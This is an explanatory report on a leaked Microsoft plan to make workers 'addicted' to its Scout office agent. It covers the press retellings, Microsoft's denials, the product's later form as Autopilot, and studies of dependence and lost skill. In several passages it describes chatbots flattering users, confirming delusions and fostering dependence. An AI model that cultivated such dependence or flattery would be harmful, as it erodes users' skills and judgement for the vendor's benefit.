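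404 Media also granted two Microsoft employees anonymity to discuss private products and documents. One, who was familiar with ClawPilot, called the addiction language "very troubling". This employee saw more and more addiction to chatbots and agents, and considered it "something no product should be making a part of its build strategy". They compared the heading to "saying the quiet part out loud", apparently taking it as a real aim that companies normally keep to themselves. They did not claim to have worked on the plan or to have seen anyone carry it out.

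The other employee asked whether addictive software wasn't the end goal of every major technology company, and joked that Microsoft was luckily "pretty bad at making addicting products" compared with some rivals. This is an odd defence, because it accepts the goal as normal and relies on Microsoft failing to achieve it. 404 Media does not report whether this person was familiar with ClawPilot, so the comment is best read as an opinion about the industry.

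### The first retellings

Android Authority published its version early the next morning. Simons quoted the heading and the troubled employee, and inferred that addiction was "a very deliberate goal" for Scout. Many social and AI platforms, he wrote, treat engagement as a key internal metric and change their features and interfaces to keep people there longer. The aim therefore didn't surprise him, but he found it unusual that somebody had put it in writing, which most big companies avoid, at least in public.

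The comparison explains why so many readers found the heading familiar, but time spent is a poor measure of success for an agent that works while its user is elsewhere. Simons partly allowed for this. After mentioning a study linking chatbots to delusions in vulnerable people, he noted that Scout is "an agentic tool rather than a general AI chatbot", though he thought readers might still reasonably "think twice" about Microsoft's other AI products. In an update on 5 June, he added Microsoft's statement that it was not encouraging dependency, which he found hard to reconcile with the heading even if Scout does reduce screen time.

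Futurism followed on the afternoon of 3 June. Landymore joked that "some copywriter at Microsoft" was in for a stern talking-to, but the listed authors were a vice president and a member of the technical staff. He named neither. He quoted both employees and the full phase-one instructions, so his readers saw much more of the evidence than Simons's did.

Landymore called the document an "alarming admission" because AI companies have long rejected the criticism that they make their models as engaging as possible, even to the point of psychological harm. He wrote that chatbots converse in natural language and often flatter their users, and that people can become unhealthily attached to them. For him, the question was whether companies knowingly exploit this. He concluded that for Microsoft to claim addiction as its "endgame" was "at best tone deaf, and at worst dangerously cynical".

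Landymore supplied all of this context. The quoted passages don't mention flattery or emotional attachment, and they describe daily dependence as coming from skills and tools for office work. "Endgame" is wrong because addiction is the first of the plan's three phases. "Tone deaf" seems fair, given how much the public already worried about AI and addiction. "Dangerously cynical" would need some sign that the authors expected people to come to harm and went ahead regardless, and nobody has published one.

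IBTimes UK quoted more of the documents than either of them on 4 June, including the separate briefing. It also added the most:

- The strategy had "surfaced online". In fact only 404 Media's report had, since no outlet has published the document.
- The document was a "highly calculated blueprint". The known text of phase one is a heading and three short sentences, with no targets or dates.
- Microsoft wanted an "indispensable, habit-forming utility for millions of users". The only user count in the quoted text is the figure of more than 1,000 employees.
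- The plan targeted "unsuspecting" office workers. This seems to be a gloss on the line about people who have never heard of OpenClaw. Most people don't know what their email program is built on either, and nobody has deceived them.
- Microsoft was embedding "OpenClaw AI models". OpenClaw is not itself a model.

"Habit-forming" is milder than "addicted" and arguably suits a tool for daily office work better. IBTimes UK may have introduced the term while paraphrasing Futurism, whose article was itself a retelling. Its sentence saying that AI firms had spent years denying that they build "highly habit-forming software" closely follows Landymore's sentence in Futurism about models designed to be engaging.

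### Dependence, prices and advertising

Kotaku, a video game site, argued on 5 June that "addicted" obviously meant dependent. It wrote that nobody was suggesting people would sit at their desks using Scout 18 hours a day and crave one more email. This reading fits the phase-one instructions well. It fits the coverage less well, because Landymore had already tied the plan to mental health crises, and the troubled employee had compared it to chatbot addiction.

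Kotaku expected the dependence to come from Scout's presence in all of Microsoft's products. That is also an inference, since the instructions attribute it to the skills and tools. Kotaku then suggested a financial motive, arguing that AI companies have spent so much that they can recover the money only by either hooking customers and then charging them enormous prices or selling their data to advertisers. As evidence for the first, it pointed to recent price rises for programmers who use Claude and Copilot.

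There are surely more than two options. A company can also charge a price that customers find worthwhile from the start, and employers were already paying for Scout through GitHub Copilot during the preview. The worry about later price rises is more convincing, because staff might have to redo a lot of work if their firm left Scout.

The business site TheStreet made a calmer version of this argument in the article that the Miami Herald carried. It said the aim need not put buyers off, because every enterprise software company wants customers to adopt its product and every major platform has some lock-in. TheStreet treated the framing as the unusual part, and asked whether the people who built Scout saw reliance as a benefit to customers or to Microsoft. Reliance could easily benefit both. If Scout saves an accountant an hour a day, she gains from relying on it, and Microsoft gains because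 she is unlikely to stop using it.

John Battelle, a journalist and media entrepreneur, thought critics were really objecting to advertising. In Battelle Media's *Should AI Be Addictive?*, he described the language of addiction as "a proxy for tech's advertising business model", under which apps such as Instagram and TikTok have grown. That made Microsoft a strange company to be at the centre of the row, since by his account it has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and has been the least successful at making addictive consumer apps. He quoted the second employee's joke in support. He was more concerned about OpenAI, which he said was building an advertising platform modelled largely on Instagram's.

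Battelle's point is a good reason to doubt that Microsoft wanted Scout to work like a social media feed. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that Microsoft wanted users to depend on Scout, because a company that charges by usage can also profit from dependence.

The advertising trade publication MediaPost took a different view. Its article *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* said that clicks and screen time matter less when an agent works in the background. If people begin to find and buy products through agents, their attachment to a particular agent could become valuable to brands. This is speculation about the future market, and the quoted documents never mention advertising.

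### From a planning heading to a claim about design

Several outlets wrote as if the quoted passages described a feature designed to make Scout addictive, but none of them does. A team can want people to become addicted to a product without building anything that would addict them, so to show that Microsoft designed Scout to be addictive, a reporter would need to point to a feature, such as notifications timed to pull people back when they try to stop.

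Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026) presented the first phase as the "primary goal" and functionality as secondary. But being first in the schedule doesn't make that phase the most important, and it also includes building new skills and tools.

The article's paraphrase of the instructions is a bigger problem. Notebookcheck says the document calls for a user experience that gets people addicted, which should increase the number of users. The instructions treat the user experience and the size of the user base as separate jobs, and connect dependence only with skills and tools. Notebookcheck's version attributes dependence to how the agent feels to use, where most people would expect addictive design, instead of to what the agent can do. A caption adds that Scout is designed to bind users to Windows, although ClawPilot also ran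 on Macs.

Notebookcheck quotes the document as listing security and compliance among the important things "to figure out moving forward", a detail that Futurism, Android Authority and IBTimes UK all left out. It arguably deserved as much attention as the heading, because the software can read a person's email and act on their computer. But it may also have been a normal thing to write about a staff pilot, and Microsoft required administrators to set controls before anyone outside the company could sign in.

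Other coverage changed a single word, replacing "addicted", which describes the user, with "addictive", which describes the product. The plan was to make people addicted, but the headline of The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* refers to a plan to make the agent "deliberately addictive". 404 Media made the same change twice. The blurb for its podcast episode *Google Employees Meme About How Bad Their AI Is* describes Microsoft as wanting to make its assistant "addictive", and the headline of its follow-up article refers to "Addictive AI". The change has some basis in the documents, because the line summing up the three phases calls ClawPilot an "addictive app", but that line doesn't identify anything in the app that would cause addiction.

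The strongest claim appears in a database of news reports about harm from AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The summary in *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns* states that Microsoft "intentionally designed" Scout to be addictive by tying it closely to the office programs people use every day. This treats a planning goal as a finished design, and ordinary integration with office software as the means of addiction.

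An AI system wrote that summary, according to a label on the page. The page also carries a warning against reporting its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, so the summary is not an OECD finding that Scout is addictive by design.

The OECD monitor classes the case as an AI hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "AI incident", in which harm has occurred. The entry's explanation says there was no evidence of harm. Like the summary above it, the explanation is AI-generated, but it is more careful, referring only to a memo that "explicitly discusses making users addicted". The entry lists consumers as the affected group, although people could get Scout only through an employer.

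The table lists these wordings from the weakest claim to the strongest, not by date. There is no sign that each outlet copied the one before it.

| Wording | Where it appears | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Make people addicted" | Strategy document | None beyond the document, since this is its own heading |
| "explicit goal of the people developing the product" | 404 Media | The heading, and proof of who wrote the plan |
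| "primary goal" | Notebookcheck | A ranking of the team's aims |
| "deliberately addictive" | The Decoder | A plan for features that would cause addiction |
| "intentionally designed" | OECD monitor | Such features in the finished product |

The quoted text meets the first two standards reasonably well and none of the others.

### One source behind many articles

News articles about Microsoft and addiction relied on 404 Media for the contents of the documents, so they don't independently confirm what the documents said. The technology news site The Information obtained Nadella's message to staff, and Android Authority received its own statement from Microsoft, but both concern the company's reaction. If 404 Media had miscopied a sentence, every later article that quoted that sentence would probably contain the same mistake.

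Some articles relied on other outlets' secondhand reports. Al Bayan's *تسريب أسود من داخل مايكروسوفت يكشف الخطة السرية لـ «مشروع جراد البحر»* (2026), an Arabic article from the United Arab Emirates, retold a New York Post story based on 404 Media's report.

DoNews' *微软内部文件曝AI产品目标* (2026), a Chinese brief labeled as AI-generated, reported that "experts" had warned about the psychological risks of AI that flatters its users, without naming any. The warning closely matches Landymore's own comment in Futurism, so the brief probably presented a reporter's opinion as expert testimony within about a day.

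*Leaked Microsoft documents reveal plan to make AI users 'addicted'* (The News International, 2026) also misreports the employees' comments. It uses "employees say" to introduce the claim that the plan is a rare case of a company stating aloud what most technology companies quietly pursue. Neither employee said this. The sentence combines one employee's remark about the quiet part with the other's view of the industry, so the two seem to agree when they actually disagreed. The article also says Scout automates tasks without a cloud connection, but Scout sends data to outside services that run its models.

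Some outlets also misreported where the story came from. MediaPost credited The Information with reporting the plan first, two days after 404 Media had done so, and said the memo had been seen on a message board. Kotaku and the Miami Herald wrote that 404 Media had published the document itself. This last error matters because it suggests that anyone could look up the heading and read the text around it.

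Windows Central, by contrast, was too cautious. *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to "make people addicted" to AI* referred to the company's "alleged plans" and said it was "impossible to tell what's true or false from the story". Some caution is sensible when only one newsroom has reported seeing a document, but the product name and features in this one closely match those on Microsoft's own pages.

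Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, may himself have relied on a retelling. According to 404 Media, when he told staff he was not sure who had written the document, he linked to Futurism's article, which names neither author. 404 Media mocked him because its own report had named both. If Nadella had read only Futurism's version, his uncertainty is easier to understand.

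## How Microsoft answered and what it did with Scout afterwards

Before publishing its story, 404 Media told Microsoft that it was writing about the words "make people addicted" and asked for comment and context. Microsoft ignored the questions and sent a link to its launch post for Scout. It gave fuller answers two days later, after the story had spread, but not to 404 Media.

### Nadella's message to staff

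On 4 June, The Information reported that Nadella had written to staff about the leak. He called addiction "absolutely a non goal!" and added, "If anything we are doing the exact opposite." He wanted AI to empower people and contribute to economic growth, and he said Microsoft should make sure its teams were clear about this. He also wrote, "Not sure what this document is or who is writing and leaking this nonsense!" and said the people responsible "may want to go work elsewhere."

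Accounts differ on who received the message. 404 Media refers only to staff, while The Decoder reports that Nadella wrote to about 50 top engineers. Both rely on The Information, and both could be right, since the engineers are staff. If only those engineers received it, Nadella was correcting a senior technical group, not announcing a policy to the whole company. The Decoder's headline says he attacked the plan "publicly", but the message was internal until someone leaked it.

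The "they" in Nadella's remark about working elsewhere covers whoever gave the document to reporters as well as Shahine and Werner, since he had just complained about "writing and leaking". He may have been angrier about the leak than about the plan. Employees with similar worries about a product would probably have noticed that he grouped writing with leaking.

Neither Nadella, in the published passages, nor Microsoft, in its press statement, claimed that the document was forged or that 404 Media had misquoted it. This is modest evidence that the document is real, because a company that could honestly call it a fake would have had good reason to do so. "Nonsense" could describe a bad plan as well as a fake one, and inviting people to work elsewhere makes little sense unless they work at Microsoft.

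### Whether Nadella could have been unaware

404 Media replied that its first article had already named the authors. Shahine had also written the launch post on Microsoft's official blog and had described his part in Scout many times on LinkedIn and his own site. 404 Media concluded that Nadella either "does not know how to read" or had lost track of some of his company's most prominent products.

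It is also possible that Nadella used ClawPilot every day without reading a plan for it, since the chief executive of a company as big as Microsoft can't read every team's documents. Or he may have known who the authors were and written as he did to keep his distance.

Still, Nadella had two days to find out. One message to Shahine, whose product Microsoft had just launched, would probably have settled who wrote the plan and what they meant by it. So his uncertainty is believable on 2 June, but much less so by 4 June. It also weakens his denial that Microsoft's teams were doing anything but "the exact opposite", because he could hardly vouch for the Scout team's aims if he didn't know that its leader had written the plan.

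Nadella's message and the heading can both be accurate. Addiction may never have been a company goal at Microsoft, even though a vice president and a colleague wrote it down as a goal for their own product. Nadella partly acknowledged this possibility when he said that teams needed to be clear about the matter.

### Microsoft's statement about screen time

A Microsoft spokesperson, whom The Decoder identifies as Frank Shaw, also told The Information that Scout was for "helping people accomplish tasks more effectively—not encouraging dependency". The spokesperson said the goal was "more time back", not more screen time.

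Android Authority received a longer version, which Simons added to his article early on 5 June. In it, Microsoft called Scout "an autonomous, personal agent for work" and cited its principles for responsible AI. It also promised to roll Scout out thoughtfully, learning from customers and giving people "clear choice and control in how they engage".

404 Media complained that Microsoft had attacked its report internally and to another outlet. The complaint fits Nadella's tone better than it fits the press statement, in which Microsoft disputed nothing 404 Media had reported.

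The phrase "not encouraging dependency" in the statement directly contradicts the strategy document, where phase one called for skills and tools that would make people "depend on it daily". Microsoft could perhaps dismiss "addicted" as a bad joke in a heading. The phase one instruction would be harder to dismiss because it specifies both the outcome and the means of reaching it, and the company did not try to do so.

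Microsoft instead talked about screen time, which is a different subject because people can depend heavily on an agent they rarely look at. A driver who uses satellite navigation spends less time studying maps but may be unable to find the way when it fails. Similarly, a manager whose agent chases late approvals looks at fewer emails, but after a year she may no longer know which approvals tend to run late.

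Even good evidence that Scout saves time would not show that users don't become dependent on it, and Microsoft gave no figures in its statement. The Decoder paraphrases Shaw as saying that Scout should lead to less screen time, but in the sentence it quotes, he only denies that Microsoft wants more.

The promise of "choice and control" is a better answer, because a person who can see what an agent has stored about her, take that data elsewhere and switch the agent off is much less likely to be stuck with it. Readers can check how far Microsoft kept that promise in the company's manuals.

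### What Microsoft had said about habit before

Microsoft had been advertising daily reliance on its AI for some time. *Introducing Copilot Actions, new agents, and tools to empower IT teams* (2024) opens by claiming that Microsoft 365 Copilot was "becoming a daily habit for people around the world". Microsoft supported this by noting that nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies used Copilot. That is poor evidence of a habit, since a company can be a customer even if few of its employees open the product. The same post gives a better figure from Bank of Queensland Group, where 70% of users were saving two and a half to five hours a week.

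A year later, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it was making Copilot "a product you'll love and won't want to work without". The same announcement introduced Work IQ, which Scout later used to learn about its users.

Microsoft's language did not change much after the leak. Its post *The End of Starting Over* (2026), from 18 November, tells readers that as Copilot and agents become part of everyday work, "you increasingly rely on them" to complete tasks and make decisions. The post is about the time people waste repeatedly explaining their role to an AI assistant. Better memory would spare them this, and it would also make leaving harder.

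This is ordinary marketing for office software, and none of the three posts mentions addiction. They promote Copilot, which had its own staff and plans, so they can't show what Shahine's team intended for Scout. They do show that Microsoft presented daily reliance as a benefit both before and after its spokesperson denied encouraging dependency.

Nadella's denial is therefore more convincing than the spokesperson's. Nothing in these posts suggests that Microsoft as a company wanted users to become addicted. But if "dependency" means relying on software every day, Microsoft was encouraging it. The spokesperson may have meant harmful dependency, which would make the denial easier to accept, but Microsoft did not define the word.

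### From Scout to Autopilot

In June, Microsoft set no date for a general release of Scout. A notice to administrators, reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, lists the Frontier preview as available immediately and says Microsoft will announce the timing of a broader rollout later.

On 25 September, Microsoft announced a new version of its Copilot app with Autopilot, an always-on agent that users give a name, a role and a goal. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes Autopilot as "previously called Scout".

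Those are the reporter's words, and Microsoft has been less explicit. Spataro presents Autopilot without mentioning Scout in the summary that opens his Ignite post of 17 November, and Microsoft's written introduction to Autopilot three days later doesn't mention Scout either. The connection is still very likely. In June, Microsoft used "Autopilot" for a category of agents and called Scout the first of them. Both products have their own identity on the company's network, work in the background and answer people in Teams. Constantin also cites GeekWire's report that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, as Scout did.

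The software has changed along with the name. Scout was a desktop app for Windows and Mac, and Microsoft said in June that it could not run on phones because it needed access to local files and commands. Autopilot runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user shuts down their laptop. It is probably best described as Scout's successor inside Copilot.

The successor reached customers slowly:

- According to Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, it was due to enter private preview at the end of September.
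- Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, reported that Autopilot would go through more restricted testing than the app's other new features, and that Microsoft had no timeline for general release.
- Spataro announced on 17 November that Autopilot was beginning to reach Frontier customers. Two other parts of the new app became generally available that day.

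A Frontier organisation could install Scout in June but had to wait until mid-November for Autopilot. Microsoft's always-on agent was still in early access at that point.

There is no evidence that the leak prompted this caution. Constantin quotes Jacob Andreou, the executive vice president in charge of Copilot, as saying that the autonomy that makes a long-running agent good also makes it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin", which sounds like a worry about security. Herrera adds that a broad release will depend on how testers rate the new tools. Ratings are a sensible check on quality, but they would not detect dependence.

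A billing change may bring Autopilot more users. Millward reported that from 2 November Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services in the Copilot licences it sells to small and midsize businesses. Autopilot requires usage-based billing, so if it is among those services, a small firm would no longer have to turn the billing on before its staff could start handing work to Autopilot.

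### The plan and its authors after June

In their published remarks, neither Nadella nor the spokesperson said whether anyone had withdrawn or rewritten the strategy document. The product's later history is weak evidence of whether the team kept following it. Phase one called for the team to keep shipping a "standalone" app, and by September Microsoft had moved the agent into its main Copilot app. Autopilot's plugins now connect it to other agents and to other companies' business services, which resembles 404 Media's description of the later phases. The team might have been following its plan, but such connections are an obvious next step for any office agent, and Microsoft could easily have added them without the document.

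Shahine does not appear to have lost his post. Another manager, Adam Sheppard, presents Autopilot in Microsoft's November video, but companies often ask product managers to give demonstrations, so this is weak evidence of who is in charge. If Nadella meant the two people who wrote the plan when he wrote about working elsewhere, the remark seems to have had no visible consequence for Shahine, the more senior of them.

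### What users can control

Readers can partly check the promise of "clear choice and control" against Microsoft's June guide to Scout and its November introduction to Autopilot. The introduction is much shorter than the guide, so a control missing from it may still exist in the product.

| Control | Scout, June 2026 | Autopilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The user can view and delete stored memories | No instructions for deleting memories |
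| Export | Skills and finished files sit on the user's computer; no steps for exporting memories | No instructions for export |
| Switching off | The user can turn off background mode and pause or delete automations | Administrators control access; no instructions for users |
| Approval | The user approves sensitive actions or chooses "Always allow" | The user approves the starting plan; administrators choose whether later actions approve automatically |

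Scout's users had quite a lot of control. According to Microsoft's guide, they could disable whole groups of tools, such as the web browser. They could also open a log of what Scout had done during its background checks.

Two of the controls were weaker than they looked. The guide gives no steps for stopping Scout from saving new memories. The FAQ tells users to stop Scout in the middle of a task by sending it a message, but it also says Scout processes messages in order, so a request to stop could presumably wait behind an earlier instruction.

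With Autopilot, employers hold more of the control that Microsoft describes. Administrators decide who gets the agent and whether it can run on company computers as well as in the cloud. They also control automatic approval, the setting that matters most for dependence because it could affect many workers at once in the way "Always allow" affected one. In Microsoft's expense demonstration, Autopilot still asks its user before submitting the form.

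Administrators also get reports on adoption, spending and the most active groups. Like the usage figures from the staff pilot, these reports can't show whether users are dependent on Scout.

Copilot's general rules may fill some of the gaps, though it is unclear whether they cover Autopilot. Microsoft's support page says that people can always delete the memories Copilot forms from their chats. Copilot also learns from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, but Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that users and administrators can only turn this learning on or off. A user might therefore have to give up all the personalization to remove one wrong conclusion about her work.

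Deleting memories and switching an agent off mainly protect privacy. They do little for a worker who wants to move to a rival product and keep what the agent has learned about her job. She would need to export that knowledge, and neither the June guide nor the November introduction explains how to export anything except Scout's skill files.

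## Whether "addicted" is the right word for what the plan describes

In the medical sense, "addicted" is the wrong word for anything in the published part of the plan. Phase one describes people relying on an office tool every day. It doesn't mention people losing control of their use, or continuing to use the tool despite harm. But software can harm people without addicting them. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that people who let an AI do their thinking perform worse when they have to manage without it.

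### Addiction, habit, dependence and lock-in

The HR manager whose agent writes her report every Monday could be in any of four situations that people loosely call addiction:

- She is addicted if she can't control how much she uses Scout and keeps using it although it is damaging her work, health or relationships.
- She has a habit if she opens Scout every morning without thinking about it. She might find it quite easy to stop.
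- She depends on Scout if doing without it would be hard or costly, for instance because she no longer knows where the figures in the report come from.
- Switching costs hold her if she would prefer a rival product but can't face rebuilding everything she has set up.

Any of these can occur without the others. A person with diabetes can depend on insulin without being addicted to it, and a gambler can be addicted to a slot machine that is no use to him.

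The psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, draws a similar line between addiction and dependence. He reserves "addiction" for a severe and lasting pattern that includes loss of control, withdrawal, and continued use despite the consequences. He defines dependence as frequent use and a felt need, not necessarily with loss of control or clear impairment. The phrase "depend on it daily" is very close to his definition of dependence.

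Vasiliu isn't entirely consistent, though. He also ranks dependence as more serious than "problematic use", which by his own definition does involve impairment or distress. Even specialists haven't settled on the vocabulary yet, so it would be harsh to expect a product plan to use it precisely.

### The plan and the criteria for gaming disorder

The nearest official model of addiction to software is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) includes in ICD-11, the current edition of its disease classification. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features of the disorder. A diagnosis also requires significant impairment in an important area of life, and the pattern would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

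| WHO's criterion | What it might look like with Scout | What phase one says |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | A worker tries to cut down and fails | Nothing about control |
| Increasing priority over other interests and daily activities | Adjusting automations crowds out her family or sleep | Use is "daily"; nothing about what it displaces |
| Continued or greater use despite negative consequences | She goes on using it after its mistakes have cost her a promotion | No consequences mentioned |
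| Significant impairment, normally over at least 12 months | Her job or relationships suffer for a year | No impairment mentioned; the staff pilot was about three months old when the plan leaked |

Phase one meets none of the WHO criteria for addiction. If the plan used "addiction" in WHO's sense, "This is already happening organically" would be reporting with approval that Microsoft employees were becoming ill within weeks of trying a new app, which is very hard to believe.

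Still, a launch plan is unlikely to list harms, and the published part of phase one is only a few sentences long. The comparison shows that the text doesn't describe addiction, but it can't rule out that some people would become addicted to the product.

In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework*, psychiatrists used the gaming criteria to diagnose problematic use of another kind of software, social media. Every patient met all the core criteria, but this is not surprising, because the psychiatrists had used those criteria to make the diagnosis.

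The patients reported spending nearly 50 hours a week on social media. An office worker could spend almost as long in Outlook and Teams because she has a lot to do. Vasiliu makes the same point about public relations specialists, whose jobs require them to use social networks every day. A doctor assessing someone's use of a work agent would learn much more from asking about control and harm than from counting hours.

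### Whether any manual recognises addiction to AI

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises the kind of addiction the plan describes. According to Vasiliu, ICD-11 includes gambling and gaming disorders. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more study.

Psychiatric Times (2025) called it "far too early" to consider adding chatbot addiction to either manual, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and few systematic studies existed. That position could change. The American Psychiatric Association announced proposals for the DSM's future in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026).

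People could be addicted to AI even though the manuals don't list it. WHO says it added gaming disorder after clinics in many parts of the world had begun treating people for it, so official recognition can come well after the first patients.

*Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes AI addiction as an emerging kind of behavioural addiction. But its definition includes compulsive use, weaker control, withdrawal and impairment, so what the Microsoft plan describes wouldn't meet it either.

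Surveys that count people as addicted to AI need careful reading. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Almost all the studies were surveys, and 20 of the 37 sampled college or university students.

Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in 32.7% of them. Its evidence of compulsive checking included an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day. That may be a warning sign in students, but an accountant who gave Scout 18 instructions a day would be using it as intended. The finding that 65.8% had tried and failed to cut down is much better evidence of a problem, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Scout.

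### Evidence from conversations with chatbots

The largest experiment on emotional dependence came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each of which paired text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

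People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, could have caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

This study was about conversation, and emotional dependence meant things like distress at being separated from the chatbot. Most of it has little bearing on an agent that files expenses while its user is in a meeting. A more relevant result is that, among heavy users, conversations on non-personal topics were associated with greater emotional dependence than open-ended ones were, so practical use isn't automatically safe. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have been relying on the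 chatbot to make decisions and solve problems, but they did not test that explanation.

The research on delusions has less to do with the plan. The study Simons mentioned in his article on the leak is *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, a Lancet Psychiatry paper by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues. The same researchers explain in a 2026 conference abstract, *Delusions by design?*, that a chatbot may confirm a person's persecutory or grandiose beliefs and so appear to amplify psychotic thinking.

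Delusions are fixed false beliefs, a different problem from addiction, and the concern about them is with long conversations. *Playing with the dials of belief* calls such cases "presumably infrequent", but no epidemiological studies have measured how common they are. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covered seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. This is a good reason to study chatbots more closely, but it provides little evidence about an agent that prepares meetings.

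### Evidence on lost skill

The experiments on skill matter more for Scout because they measure what people can do after the AI is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

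| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve the easy problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. They fixed this in the second experiment with an unaided test at the start, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

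How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and those participants later solved 65% of the problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

Asking for the answer is the closest thing in these experiments to delegating work to Scout. But the session lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. It may also reflect missed practice more than lost ability, because the control group had just worked through a dozen or so problems on their own and many in the AI group had not.

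That distinction matters in an office because a new recruit whose agent writes the Monday report from the first week may never learn to write one. An experienced HR manager who hands the report to an agent already knows how and may lose the skill slowly, if at all.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial closer to real work, in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later unaided test and didn't finish the learning task significantly faster. Those who delegated to the AI scored lowest. The trial was small, and the developers were learning something new, whereas Scout mostly takes over chores its users have done many times.

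Convenience may make the problem worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers gave people logic puzzles and varied how much it cost them to ask a simulated AI for help. People asked more when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. After setting up a Scout automation, the user doesn't have to ask at all.

### Evidence on checking the AI's work

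More than a year before the leak, Microsoft researchers had published a warning about checking AI output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, the group ClawPilot was built for. Six of its seven authors worked at Microsoft Research and the seventh at Carnegie Mellon University.

The workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI and more often when they were more confident in themselves. These are self-reports, and the workers may have trusted the AI most with easy tasks that needed little thought. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, while 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft products such as Word, so the study was mostly about chat.

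Lee and colleagues also recall an old problem with automation that applies closely to Scout. If a machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a person, that person gets less practice in judgement and may be unprepared for them. For example, if an agent handles every ordinary expense claim, its user has to judge the strange ones after seeing few normal ones to compare them with.

### Evidence from agents that act

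Very little research covers work delegated to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that most studies of trust in AI concern people who make decisions with an AI's help. In one exception it describes, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement both affected how well people judged when to trust it.

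*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), the study closest to Scout, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw itself for five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. The students were happy to let the agent find files and plan. For the email, their average trust fell to 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve the action beforehand rose to 4.65.

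Some students regretted letting the agent act even when they rated the result a success, because it had done something they would not have authorised. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". This is some evidence against the idea that one successful task leads smoothly to the next, since a person might let the agent manage her calendar for years and never let it send an email.

But each session lasted about 45 minutes, and none of the students had used OpenClaw or a similar agent before. Their caution could fade. With Scout, a worker who got tired of approving emails could choose "Always allow", and an experiment this short can't show how many people would.

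Data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that people loosen control with experience. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Experienced users more often approved actions automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the study drew on millions of interactions.

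The extra interruptions are mildly reassuring because they show that experienced users were still watching. They don't prove that people were checking more closely, because someone on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop a mistake, while someone who approves each step can refuse.

Programmers also have an advantage over most office workers, since they can run their code to see whether it works. An HR manager can't test her Monday report that way. The tasks in these studies can be easy to check, too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company, who gave their agents fairly small jobs that they could review afterwards.

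None of these studies followed office workers who used an agent for months and then lost access to it. Such a study would provide the most important evidence about dependence on Scout.

### Slang for a useful tool

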